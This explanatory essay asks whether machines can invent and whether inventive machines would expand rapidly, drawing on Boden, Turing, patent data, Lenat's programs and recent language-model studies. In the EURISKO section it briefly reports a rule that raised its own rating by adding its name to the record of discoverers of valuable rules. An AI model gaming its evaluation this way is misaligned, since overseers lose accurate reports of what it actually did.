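# Whether Machines Can Be Inventive, and Whether Inventive Machines Would Expand Rapidly

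## What it means to invent

Machine invention is the production, by a computer system, of ideas that are both new and useful, such as a proof, a drug molecule, a circuit, or a better way of training other computer systems. Researchers have wanted it since artificial intelligence got its name. The philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) recalls in *Computer Models of Creativity* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people remember as the birth of the field, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. Doubts that a machine could invent go back further, to the 1840s. More recently, people have also asked what would happen if machines could invent. Such machines might invent better machines, and some writers expect this loop to carry knowledge far beyond what people have reached.

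### New, useful, and new to whom

Patent law offers a plain definition of an invention. Under the United States Code's *Title 35*, a person may patent a "new and useful" process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter, or an improvement to one. Both adjectives are needed, since a meaningless string of letters can be new without being useful. Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity* traces this concern to Immanuel Kant, who remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

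Psychologists who study creativity mostly use the same two conditions, novelty and usefulness. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) scores an idea on each and multiplies the scores. Inventing the wheel today would get full marks for usefulness and zero for novelty, while designing an aeroplane out of cinder blocks would get the reverse. Multiplying gives both ideas a creativity score of zero, which seems right, whereas adding would make both look highly creative.

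Simonton's own formula for creativity, C = N × U × S, adds surprise as a third factor to novelty and usefulness, with each factor between 0 and 1. Surprise represents the patent examiner's requirement that an invention not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In Simonton's example, Lorentz and FitzGerald explained the null result of the Michelson–Morley experiment with equations strictly equivalent to those of Einstein's special relativity, so the two explanations score equally on novelty and usefulness. He counts Einstein's as more creative because it did not come from the expertise that classical physicists already had.

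How surprising an invention is affects how much credit its inventor deserves, but it matters much less to what the invention then does. An obvious improvement to a battery can add as much capacity as a brilliant one. For questions about consequences, it is therefore enough to define an invention as something new and useful, and to treat surprise as a further mark of quality.

Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls P-creative (for psychological), from ideas that nobody has had before, which she calls H-creative (for historical). Plainer names are *new to the system* and *new to the world*. To be patented, an invention must be new to the world. An inventor cannot patent something that was in a printed publication, on sale or otherwise available to the public before the filing date, with an exception for the inventor's own disclosures in the preceding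 year. Early programs produced both kinds of idea. Some rediscovered scientific generalisations that were centuries old, and in the early 1980s one designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent.

Boden thinks the science of creativity should concentrate on ideas that are new to the system, because the mental process is the same whether or not somebody else had the idea first. That seems right for explaining creativity, but only ideas new to the world count when judging a system's effect on the world, because rediscovery adds little. It is also hard to tell whether an idea is new to a system that learned from enormous quantities of text, since the idea may have appeared in its training data.

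### Three ways of having a new idea

Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds out what is possible within the mostly unspoken rules of an accepted style of thinking, as when a chemist makes another molecule of a known family. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules. Friedrich von Kekulé did this when he proposed that benzene is a ring, which broke the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up aromatic chemistry, which chemists then spent many years exploring.

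The border between exploring and transforming is vague, and Boden admits it. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes possible some structure that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. A claim that machines explore but never transform therefore rests partly on a judgement of degree. It would also concede a lot. On Boden's account the great majority of what even celebrated scientists do is exploration, and Crick and Watson spent most of their time in spaces that their rare moments of transformation had opened. (Whether recombination, the joining of parts already known, deserves the name of invention at all is a separate dispute.)

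Boden argues that combination is harder for a computer than transformation, the reverse of what most people would guess. A computer can pair stored concepts endlessly, but most of the pairs are worthless, and picking out the apt ones takes a wide knowledge of the world. The joke program JAPE, which produces riddles such as a "low-comotive" for a depressed train, needed a network of more than 30,000 word entries, with spelling, sound and grammar attached, and explicit rules for which entries suit which kind of joke. Transformation turned out to be more tractable. Programs that make random changes to their own rules, on the model of genetic mutation, already existed and helped to design engines. Often, however, a person had to choose among the results, and Boden's essay for the IAI, *AI Artificial Imagination*, concludes that the key problem is relevance, or value. Her earlier *Creativity and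 artificial intelligence* had already forecast that evaluating new ideas would be harder for AI than generating them.

Boden wrote in 2009 that no AI system had anything like an ordinary adult's stock of concepts. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of such a stock from text. Much of the present disagreement about machine invention is over whether they have also learned to tell an apt combination of concepts from a silly one.

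### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Later writers made this the standard argument against creative machines.

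Lovelace granted the engine more than her famous sentence suggests. She pointed out in her notes that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations. Its results could therefore be new, but she denied that it could find the procedure or anticipate a mathematical truth for itself. She also thought that mathematics would benefit indirectly, because people who recast it for the engine would come to see it in new ways.

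Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, answered Lovelace's objection in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence. He first argues that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to believe that a machine could originate something, but that this does not prove that none can. To the complaint that a machine can never do anything "really new", he replies by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. He then considers the claim that machines can never surprise us, and reports that they often surprised him, mostly because he had not carefully calculated what they would do. He argues that people who find this impossible wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

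The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* finds it peculiar to turn a point about originating into a point about surprising. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues criticized the change more harshly in 2001, according to a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Mind Matters (2020) reproduces. They argued that computers do unintended things because programmers are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware fails, and that none of this amounts to originating. The critics have a point, because a bug can surprise its programmer without being an invention.

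Turing gave a better answer later in the same paper. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. Its teacher would often know little about what went on inside it, so it would be strange to claim that the machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. Lovelace had assumed that a person supplies the procedure, and that assumption fails, at least in its plain form, when a machine acquires its procedure by learning. A critic can still say that the credit belongs to whoever designed the learning process, but the same reasoning would give a school the credit for its pupils' discoveries.

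In the same pages, Turing anticipates the argument about growth by comparing minds to atomic piles. An idea presented to most minds, he says, gives rise on average to less than one further idea, so the effect dies away, as it does when a neutron enters a pile below critical size. If each idea prompted half an idea on average, one idea from outside would yield two in all, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). He says a small proportion of minds are "supercritical", so that a single idea leads to a second, a third and eventually a whole theory. Turing asks whether a machine could be made supercritical, but does not claim to know.

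### Generation, selection, accumulation

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an early 2025 essay on the risks of advanced AI, divides invention into three steps: generation of candidates, selection of those that work better, and open-ended accumulation, in which new candidates build on the ones already kept.

Biological evolution shows the steps at their simplest. Mutation generates variants, and those that work better leave more descendants. Later mutations act on organisms that already carry the earlier improvements, so a long series of small changes can produce an eye. No step requires understanding, but without it the process takes an enormous amount of trial and error, so evolution can work only on problems that allow that much.

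As a contrast, the essay imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics than they took in, although they received no new information. They too generate candidates (conjectures and attempted proofs), discard most of them, and build on the rest. But they get no outside feedback on which ideas are right, so they select by their sense of whether an idea is plausible, coherent and important. The essay calls this sense discernment, while others call it taste or judgement. The essay stresses that it improves with practice, even when no outside authority checks the answers.

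Most research lies between the two cases. Experiments supply evidence, but researchers need judgement to choose which experiments are worth doing and to interpret the results. To show that judgement matters, the essay cites the history of science, in which some scientists made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

The process stalls if any step is missing. A system that only generates ideas needs people to sort the useful ones from the nonsense. Mathematicians who burned their notes and forgot their work every evening would prove the same easy theorems each day.

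### How a language model learns

Most of the machines in the current debate are language models, and a few terms are needed to see where the three steps might take place in them. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real next word more probable. Over trillions of words, the weights come to hold grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning that no programmer wrote down. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model works with whatever fits into its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. This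 text consists of the user's question, any accompanying documents and the model's own notes so far.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the model further on its own attempts. The model tries a problem many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This is close to Turing's idea of teaching a machine by rewards and punishments. The score can come from a *verifier*, an outside procedure that checks whether a candidate works. The proof checker Lean can confirm with certainty that a formal proof is correct, and a set of tests can show whether a program does its job. Chess has a verifier built into its rules, so the program AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself, with no new games from human players. Within chess, AlphaZero has the whole triad: it generates moves, the result of the game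 selects among them, and the weights accumulate what worked.

Chess is a narrow domain in which results can be checked. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* observes that law, military strategy, macroeconomics and running a business have no comparable verifier, and that developers who train models on checkable problems hope the skill will carry over to uncheckable ones. It also finds that the language models of its time were poor at accumulating what they learned. A person who notices a mistake can correct a belief permanently, whereas a model with fixed weights must either record the correction in its context window, which is far more limited, or be trained again. The weights can in principle be changed during use, but networks tend to lose old abilities as they gain new ones.

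### Two linked questions

This raises two questions. The first is whether machines can produce ideas that are new to the world and do more than rearrange what people already knew. The second is whether that ability would make machine influence grow fast, meaning the share of research, production and decision-making that machines carry out.

Whether inventive machines would expand rapidly depends on how much of inventing they can do. Suppose a system proposes a million candidates a day, but only people can judge them, at a rate of a hundred a day. The system then yields only the good candidates among those hundred, and making it ten times faster adds almost nothing. People's pace also sets the limit if they have to carry each discovery into the next round of work. One machine-made idea can lead to more than one other at machine speed, which is Turing's supercritical case, only if machines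 generate, select and accumulate ideas without waiting for people. Even then, growth could be slow, because good ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a working idea may still have to wait for experiments, factories, money or permission.

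## Whether recombining known ideas counts as invention

The most common objection to machine invention is that machines only rearrange what people have already thought. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* states that a language model can only output text based on its training data, so it cannot write about scientific breakthroughs that have yet to happen. O'Reilly's *Creativity Isn't Just Remixing* similarly argues that although there would have been no Beethoven without Haydn and Mozart, a machine trained on their music would probably produce a dull mix of the two.

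Models can state true things that their training data never contained, so it is wrong to say that they only repeat what they were trained on. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) varied how many of the facts in a model's training data occurred only once. A birdwatcher who has seen many species exactly once can infer that there are many more she has not seen. By similar reasoning, a well-calibrated model trained on many one-off facts has to leave some probability for statements absent from its data. The false ones are called hallucinations, but others are true. In two model families, models trained on more one-off facts produced more of these true statements, although the effect weakened when repeated training damaged the models' calibration.

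Such discoveries only have to be new to the system, and each may still be a rearrangement of familiar parts. Critics can therefore still make a milder form of the objection, that machines recombine known ideas and that recombining is not inventing.

### Invention as new combinations

Many people who study human invention would count recombining known ideas as invention. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as carrying out "new combinations" of things already within reach. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued that people build every technology out of earlier technologies, and that each new one can then become a component of later ones. He also held that technologies put natural phenomena to use, so in his account novelty can come from those phenomena as well as from existing parts.

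*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how often inventions combine technologies. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, from a list of about 161,000. The paper treats each code as a part and each patent as a set of parts. Seventy-seven per cent of the patents carried at least two codes. The share with only one has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent.

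Youn and colleagues then measured how often a patent introduces a new combination of technology codes. Suppose earlier patents include one coded A and another coded A and B. A new patent coded A and B reuses an existing combination, while one coded C, D and E adds a new one. Over almost the whole period, about 60 per cent of patents introduced a new combination and 40 per cent reused an old one. The numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, but patents kept introducing new combinations at the same rate. Youn and colleagues conclude that combining existing technologies drives invention almost entirely.

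This is good evidence that recombination counts as invention in the ordinary sense, since most patented inventions look like recombinations, but it is weaker evidence that invention involves nothing else. A patent examiner has to decide whether existing codes can describe an invention or a new one is needed, and any tendency to prefer existing codes would make new principles look like combinations of old ones. The count also gives every patent the same weight. Youn and colleagues describe the laser as a combination of reflective cavities, a medium that intensifies light, and a source of light at the right wavelength. But the reason for combining those parts was stimulated emission, in which light prompts an atom to give out more light of the same kind. That idea came from theoretical physics, and a list of components would not have suggested it.

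### How many combinations there are

A stock of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. For 1,000 parts, that makes 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Someone who spent a minute on each, for 2,000 hours a year, would get through the pairs in about four years and the triples in nearly 1,400. There are about 41 billion sets of four. Even these figures are too low, because they ignore the different ways of joining the same parts. Each further part also adds a lot: the 1,001st creates 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples. (The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this multiplication.)

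The Patent Office's 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs. Youn and colleagues found a huge gap between the possible combinations and those inventors had used, and it widened over time because the average patent came to combine more codes. They suggest several reasons for the gap, including professional habits and markets that keep technology on established paths. Many combinations are also useless, and Youn and colleagues give the examples of exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes.

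A set of 1,000 parts can form about 166 million triples. If one triple in a million is any good, there are about 166 good ones, and a short program could print them all by printing every triple. Nobody would call that program an inventor, because a reader would still have to find the good ones. The people who built the laser also recombined known ideas, so we learn very little about a machine from being told that it "only recombines". The program and the people differ in degree, by how many bad combinations somebody has to go through for each good one, and machines can improve on this.

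### The case that something more is needed

Some critics accept that recombination can be inventive but say that machines lack a further ability. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning* grants that AI models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem. The lab says they struggle to revise the problem itself, which it identifies with Boden's transformational creativity. It attributes this difficulty to training objectives and the way optimisation works.

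Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote, and reinforcement learning rewards it for solving a problem as somebody posed it. Neither directly rewards rejecting the problem. Kekulé's ring structure for benzene would have scored zero if an examiner had scored him on finding the correct chain of carbon atoms.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) examines a famous case, Einstein's general theory of relativity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses an old division of reasoning into deduction (drawing consequences from given rules), induction (finding a rule behind many observations) and abduction (explaining something puzzling). He thinks machines already do induction well and are fast learning deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that they can do ordinary abduction, as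 when a doctor picks the likeliest of several known diseases. But he denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

General relativity is a hard case because Newton's theory left so little unexplained. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity, as the theory required. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and Zahavy expects that it too would have patched the theory with something like Vulcan. The history supports him on the lack of data. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) notes that all the phenomena characteristic of the theory were unknown when Einstein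 published it.

According to Zahavy, Einstein made the leap by imagining a person falling from a roof and concluding that the person would feel no gravity. He thinks a machine would need something comparable, namely a simulated physical world in which it can intervene and see what happens.

This is a serious argument, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. Zahavy himself says that a conflict between theories drove Einstein, since Newton's gravity acted at a distance while Maxwell's electromagnetism worked through fields. He finds it plausible that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light clashes with Newton's absolute time. A contradiction is also an error signal, and finding one takes no new measurements. He also thinks a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest.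 That leaves the choice of assumptions as the missing step, which is a large gap but much narrower than invention as a whole.

The argument from training objectives also has a gap, because a process can produce abilities it never rewarded. Natural selection never rewarded anybody for understanding gravity, yet it produced the brains that came to understand it. A model trained to predict scientists' writing might pick up the habit of questioning a problem, because scientists sometimes do this in their writing. The objective is a reason to expect the habit to be rare. The lab itself comes close to this conclusion, saying that transformational creativity does not emerge naturally and then proposing ways to encourage it.

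The evidence that invention requires a body or a simulated world is mostly Einstein's recollection of how he thought. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* gives a reason to be cautious about such recollections. Einstein later described his path to the theory as a pursuit of mathematical beauty, but historians who went through his notebooks and letters equation by equation found that this was a myth.

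### Do people meet the standard?

Most scientists would fail Zahavy's test, so a machine that falls short of Einstein may still be as inventive as nearly everyone who holds a patent. The astronomers who believed in Vulcan were competent, and they did what Zahavy predicts a machine would do. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has written that he found school easy but was then a mediocre researcher. He found it very hard to question what he had learned, and if something was not in a book, he could invent only fairly useless variations on known theory.

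The critic can fairly reply that humankind needs only a few people who break the rules, and gets them because people differ, whereas a million copies of one model may all share the same blind spot. So the comparison with the average scientist shows that machines could do most inventive work, but not that a world of machine researchers would produce the rare changes of framework on which much of the other work depends.

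Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, use geometry to describe what present AI agents (language models that can use tools and act in several steps) lack. Interpolation means searching between known examples, extrapolation means searching beyond them, and hyperpolation means searching outside the dimensions in which they lie. Someone who knows only points on a line can fill in the gaps or go further along it, but has to hyperpolate to think of a plane. In their view, present agents interpolate and extrapolate, with results that can be valuable, novel and surprising, but do not yet hyperpolate. They think this is true even of an agent that writes its own tools, because the tools still come from a probabilistic model of human language.

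That last step is weak. A probabilistic model of language normally gives some probability, however tiny, to every sequence of words, including the text of theories that nobody has thought of. Such a model could therefore produce any of them in principle, and the dispute is again about how likely the good ones are. Franceschelli and Musolesi also accept that further training could push a model away from the human patterns it started with. Einstein, too, built largely on earlier work. When he needed mathematics for curved spacetime, his friend Marcel Grossmann found it in existing work on curvature. General relativity, the standard example of a transformation, is thus in part a new combination of gravity with existing geometry.

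The record so far supports the critics. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two, such as protein-structure prediction and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but their entry for AI frameworks is a question mark. They don't treat this gap as inevitable, and they attribute the recent emphasis on prediction to what people have chosen to build and reward. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap. The Schwarzschild metric, for example, is technically one solution of Einstein's equations, but it revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood the theory. The gap is therefore evidence about the systems of 2026, which were built largely for other purposes, but only weak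 evidence about what such systems can ever do.

### New outputs and new methods

In Mind Matters' *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs*, the engineer Georgios Mappouras distinguishes a new output from a new method. A chess engine finds moves that surprise grandmasters, but people had the idea of combining tree search with pruning, which skips unpromising branches, and the engine carried out that method at great speed. He says the same of evolutionary programs that arrive at odd values for the parts of a circuit, and of language models. People designed the architecture, the learning procedure and the objective, so in his view the innovation is theirs.

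Mappouras counts it as innovation when somebody sees that two existing methods will work well together. He therefore agrees that recombination can be invention, but denies that machines do it at the level of methods.

Mappouras's distinction works well for chess, where the output is a move, but fails when the output is itself a method. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for instance, searches for better programs, and a better program is a new way of solving a problem. One could still give all the credit to whoever designed the search, as with Turing's child machine, but Mappouras does not go that far, since he says he would change his mind if a system autonomously invented fundamentally new algorithms. His claim can therefore be tested by whether machine-made methods become as original and widely useful as his own examples, which include public-key cryptography and the Fast Fourier Transform.

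### Asking for a discovery that the model has not read about

Part of this dispute is about what "recombination" means. If it covers any arrangement of existing words and symbols, then every written theory is recombination, and the term doesn't distinguish machines' ideas from people's. A narrower claim is that no machine, given everything known before a change of framework, would propose the change. That claim could be false, so it is worth testing. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone can test for transformational creativity systematically, since designing the tasks would itself take transformational creativity. But some past changes of framework can serve as tasks without anyone having to design new ones.

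Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test in which an AI system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911, to see whether it derives something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (2025) sets out a general version, in which a machine receives all human knowledge from before a known breakthrough and has to produce something at least equivalent. A committee reviews the training, and the prompt must contain no hint of the answer. That last condition is hard to meet. For example, one of the suggested challenges is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. That question would give away a good part of special relativity, because nobody had measured time dilation when Einstein published the theory in 1905.

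Telling a modern model to forget what came later does not work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested current models by asking them to write as if they lived in an earlier period. The results were unconvincing, and up to 20 per cent contained a disclaimer, such as a remark that the writer was unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". Only a small model trained from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914 was free of later ideas, and it wrote much less fluently.

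The largest attempt described so far is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion fragments of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They propose testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or Turing's machines of 1936, but they report no results for these. They did test whether models that had never read about digital computers could write new Python programs after seeing a few examples. With 100 tries at each problem, the models solved some, and larger models did slightly better. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The decoder was new to the system and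 suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but it is a far smaller step than relativity.

Levine and colleagues filtered anachronistic documents out of talkie's training data, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that later information can get through because a book from 1925 may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, a library may record the wrong date, or an editor may have added footnotes decades later. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts into the transcription. Levine and colleagues also introduced some modern influence by using present-day Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation.

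Researchers can measure some of this leakage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its own historical model and others on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cut-off exposes a leak, but a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't show whether there was one, because the model may have learned it from a modern account that slipped in. This is a problem for discovery tests because a single modern footnote to a paper on Mercury's orbit could reveal the answer without being detected by questions about dated events.

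A cheaper approach is to disguise known discoveries. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, reword landmark ideas as puzzles without their technical terms. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers tested the effect of disguise by giving a model pairs of rival explanations and asking which one reinterpreted the problem. It chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the real names visible, but only 48 per cent, about the same as guessing, once every quantity had been renamed. The model seems to have been recalling history, but that can't explain the whole drop, because two of the five episodes were artificial, with no history to remember, and on those the score fell from 83 to 25 per cent. The model probably also used the names to work out what the quantities meant. Relativity, the favourite example for these tests, is among the hardest to disguise. The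 model scored 100 per cent on it with or without the real names, because the theory's characteristic square-root formula is recognisable whatever the letters are called.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) avoids the problem of recall by using invented worlds, but the designer of each world also decides what there is to find in it. The paper splits the physicist's work into separate steps, such as inducing a regularity and stating it so that others can apply it.

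For now, a historical test would be hard to interpret, because a success might come from later text that leaked into the training data, and a failure might only mean that the model was weak. Levine and colleagues found that ordinary machine-read scans of old books give 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of human transcriptions. They estimate they can gather well over a trillion fragments of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and nobody expected that system to discover general relativity even with modern physics in its training data. A fairer experiment would compare the historical model with a modern one of equal size on discoveries of graded difficulty, starting with small improvements that many people at the time could have made. Alternatively, researchers could ask present-day models for results that nobody has published yet, so that no later text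 could leak.

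## How machines generate new ideas

To invent anything, a machine needs candidate ideas, which it usually gets by changing ones it already has. How many of the changes make sense depends on how the machine represents its ideas. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat encountered this in the 1970s and 1980s with two programs, AM and EURISKO, and his experience is still a good guide to what machines generate easily and what they generate badly.

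### Why Lenat's programs stalled

Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) as his doctoral project at Stanford, which he finished in 1976. He gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and some 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging which were interesting. Its only goal was to find interesting things. AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew these ideas, but Lenat had not given them to AM.

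AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp. Its program for testing whether two lists are equal compares their first items, then repeats the test on the rest. AM deleted the comparison of items, which left a program that tests only whether two lists have the same length. This edit took AM from lists to numbers, since a number is what all lists of the same length have in common. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's early success to Lisp's closeness to mathematics. Elementary mathematical concepts have short Lisp definitions, so a small edit to one definition often produces another meaningful one. By contrast, a random edit to machine code usually produces a program that crashes.

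As AM moved further from its starting concepts, its definitions grew longer and fewer edits to them gave meaningful results. Its rules of thumb also suited sets better than numbers, and AM could not change them. Lenat therefore built EURISKO, which could alter its own rules. At first this worked badly, because he had written each rule as one large block of Lisp and almost any edit broke it. He then divided the rules into many small labelled parts, so that changing one part usually gave another usable rule. EURISKO later designed fleets that won a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1981 and 1982, although Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. One new fault was a rule that gained a high rating by finding rules that had proved valuable and adding its own name to the record of their discoverers.

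EURISKO also stopped producing good ideas. Lenat concluded that his programs had too little knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Other researchers doubted how much the programs had done on their own. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's written account of AM did not match the program closely enough to show where its discoveries came from.

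A language model has much of the knowledge that Lenat's programs lacked, and it represents ideas in a more flexible way. Ordinary language can express almost any idea, and a trained model can replace one word in a sentence and adjust the rest so that it still makes sense. Few of its variations are gibberish, and its difficulty is instead that too many are ordinary.

### How a language model chooses its words

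A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. The network computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If word *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the *temperature*, a number that whoever runs the model can often set. At *T* = 1 the software draws from the probabilities that the model learned. A lower temperature favours the likeliest words even more, and a higher one makes the choice more even. Suppose that a text begins "The heart works like a" and that only three words can follow:

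| Next word | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pump | 3 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| clock | 1 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| furnace | 0 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

"Pump" scores highest because people have called the heart a pump since Harvey. In a model trained only on books from before Harvey, "furnace" might well have scored highest, and the model would hardly ever have drawn "pump". Training gives a high probability to what people have often written, which excludes new ideas because nobody has written them yet.

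The effect compounds because an idea takes more than one word. If an unusual idea needs five choices in a row that are each as unlikely as "furnace", a model at *T* = 1 makes all five about once in 7.6 million attempts. At *T* = 2 it makes them about once in 18,000. But a higher temperature also raises the probability of the tens of thousands of words in a real vocabulary that make no sense at a given point. It doesn't favour unusual words that begin good ideas over those that begin nonsense. In *Alien Recombination*, which deals with visual art, searching for combinations of concepts that no artist was likely to think of worked better than raising the temperature alone.

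Later training tends to narrow the choice further. Developers usually train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that this made its answers much less varied than ordinary training on examples did.

### How alike machine ideas are

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto measured how often a language model repeats its ideas, while building an idea generator to compare with human researchers. They had a Claude model write 4,000 short research ideas on each topic and discarded every idea that was too similar to an earlier one. About 200, or 5 per cent, were left. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the total grew, so another 4,000 would have added few new ones.

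Later work found the same thing across more models and prompts. NoveltyBench, a test from 2025, gives a model a request that has many good answers, collects several responses, and counts how many differ in a way that a reader would notice. Twenty leading models gave less varied answers than human writers did, and the larger models in a family were often less varied than the smaller ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with each other. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver.

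A 2026 revision of *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to invention than metaphor is. It gives 35 models pairs of unrelated things, such as democracy and banking, and asks them to invent a concept that joins the two. Of the 2,070 concepts they invented, 412 shared at least two properties with a concept that another model had invented from the same pair. For instance, one model invented "vote insurance" and another a "legitimacy stress test", but both concepts protected votes and put an election commission in charge. Models from the same family overlapped more than twice as often as models from different companies (9.3 per cent against 4.1 per cent). Human scientists also make the same discoveries independently, so some overlap is normal, but the figures support the worry that a million copies of one model would share their blind spots.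 They also suggest that using several companies' models would only partly help.

All these counts compare answers with other answers, which shows whether a model repeats itself but not whether its ideas are new to the world. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* instead compares a model's text with its training data. Its score is the harmonic mean of a quality rating and the share of word sequences in the text that never occur in the training data. A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a text that is 90 per cent unseen but has a quality rating of 10 per cent scores 18 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50 per cent. The score can still treat an old idea as new if it is expressed in new words.

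### Whether reinforcement learning widens the range

Reinforcement learning could in principle free a model from the patterns in its training text, since it rewards the model for solving problems rather than for imitating human writing. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often.

Most of the argument relies on a measure called *pass-at-k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass-at-k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For example, a model might solve problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent before training, then solve A in 90 per cent and B in none afterwards. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. With 500 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both problems before training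 but only A afterwards. Training has made the model more reliable on average but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they had started from, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helped models find good solutions in fewer attempts, but that the starting models could already reach those solutions. Learning from a stronger model's worked answers, by contrast, did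 extend the range of problems a model could solve.

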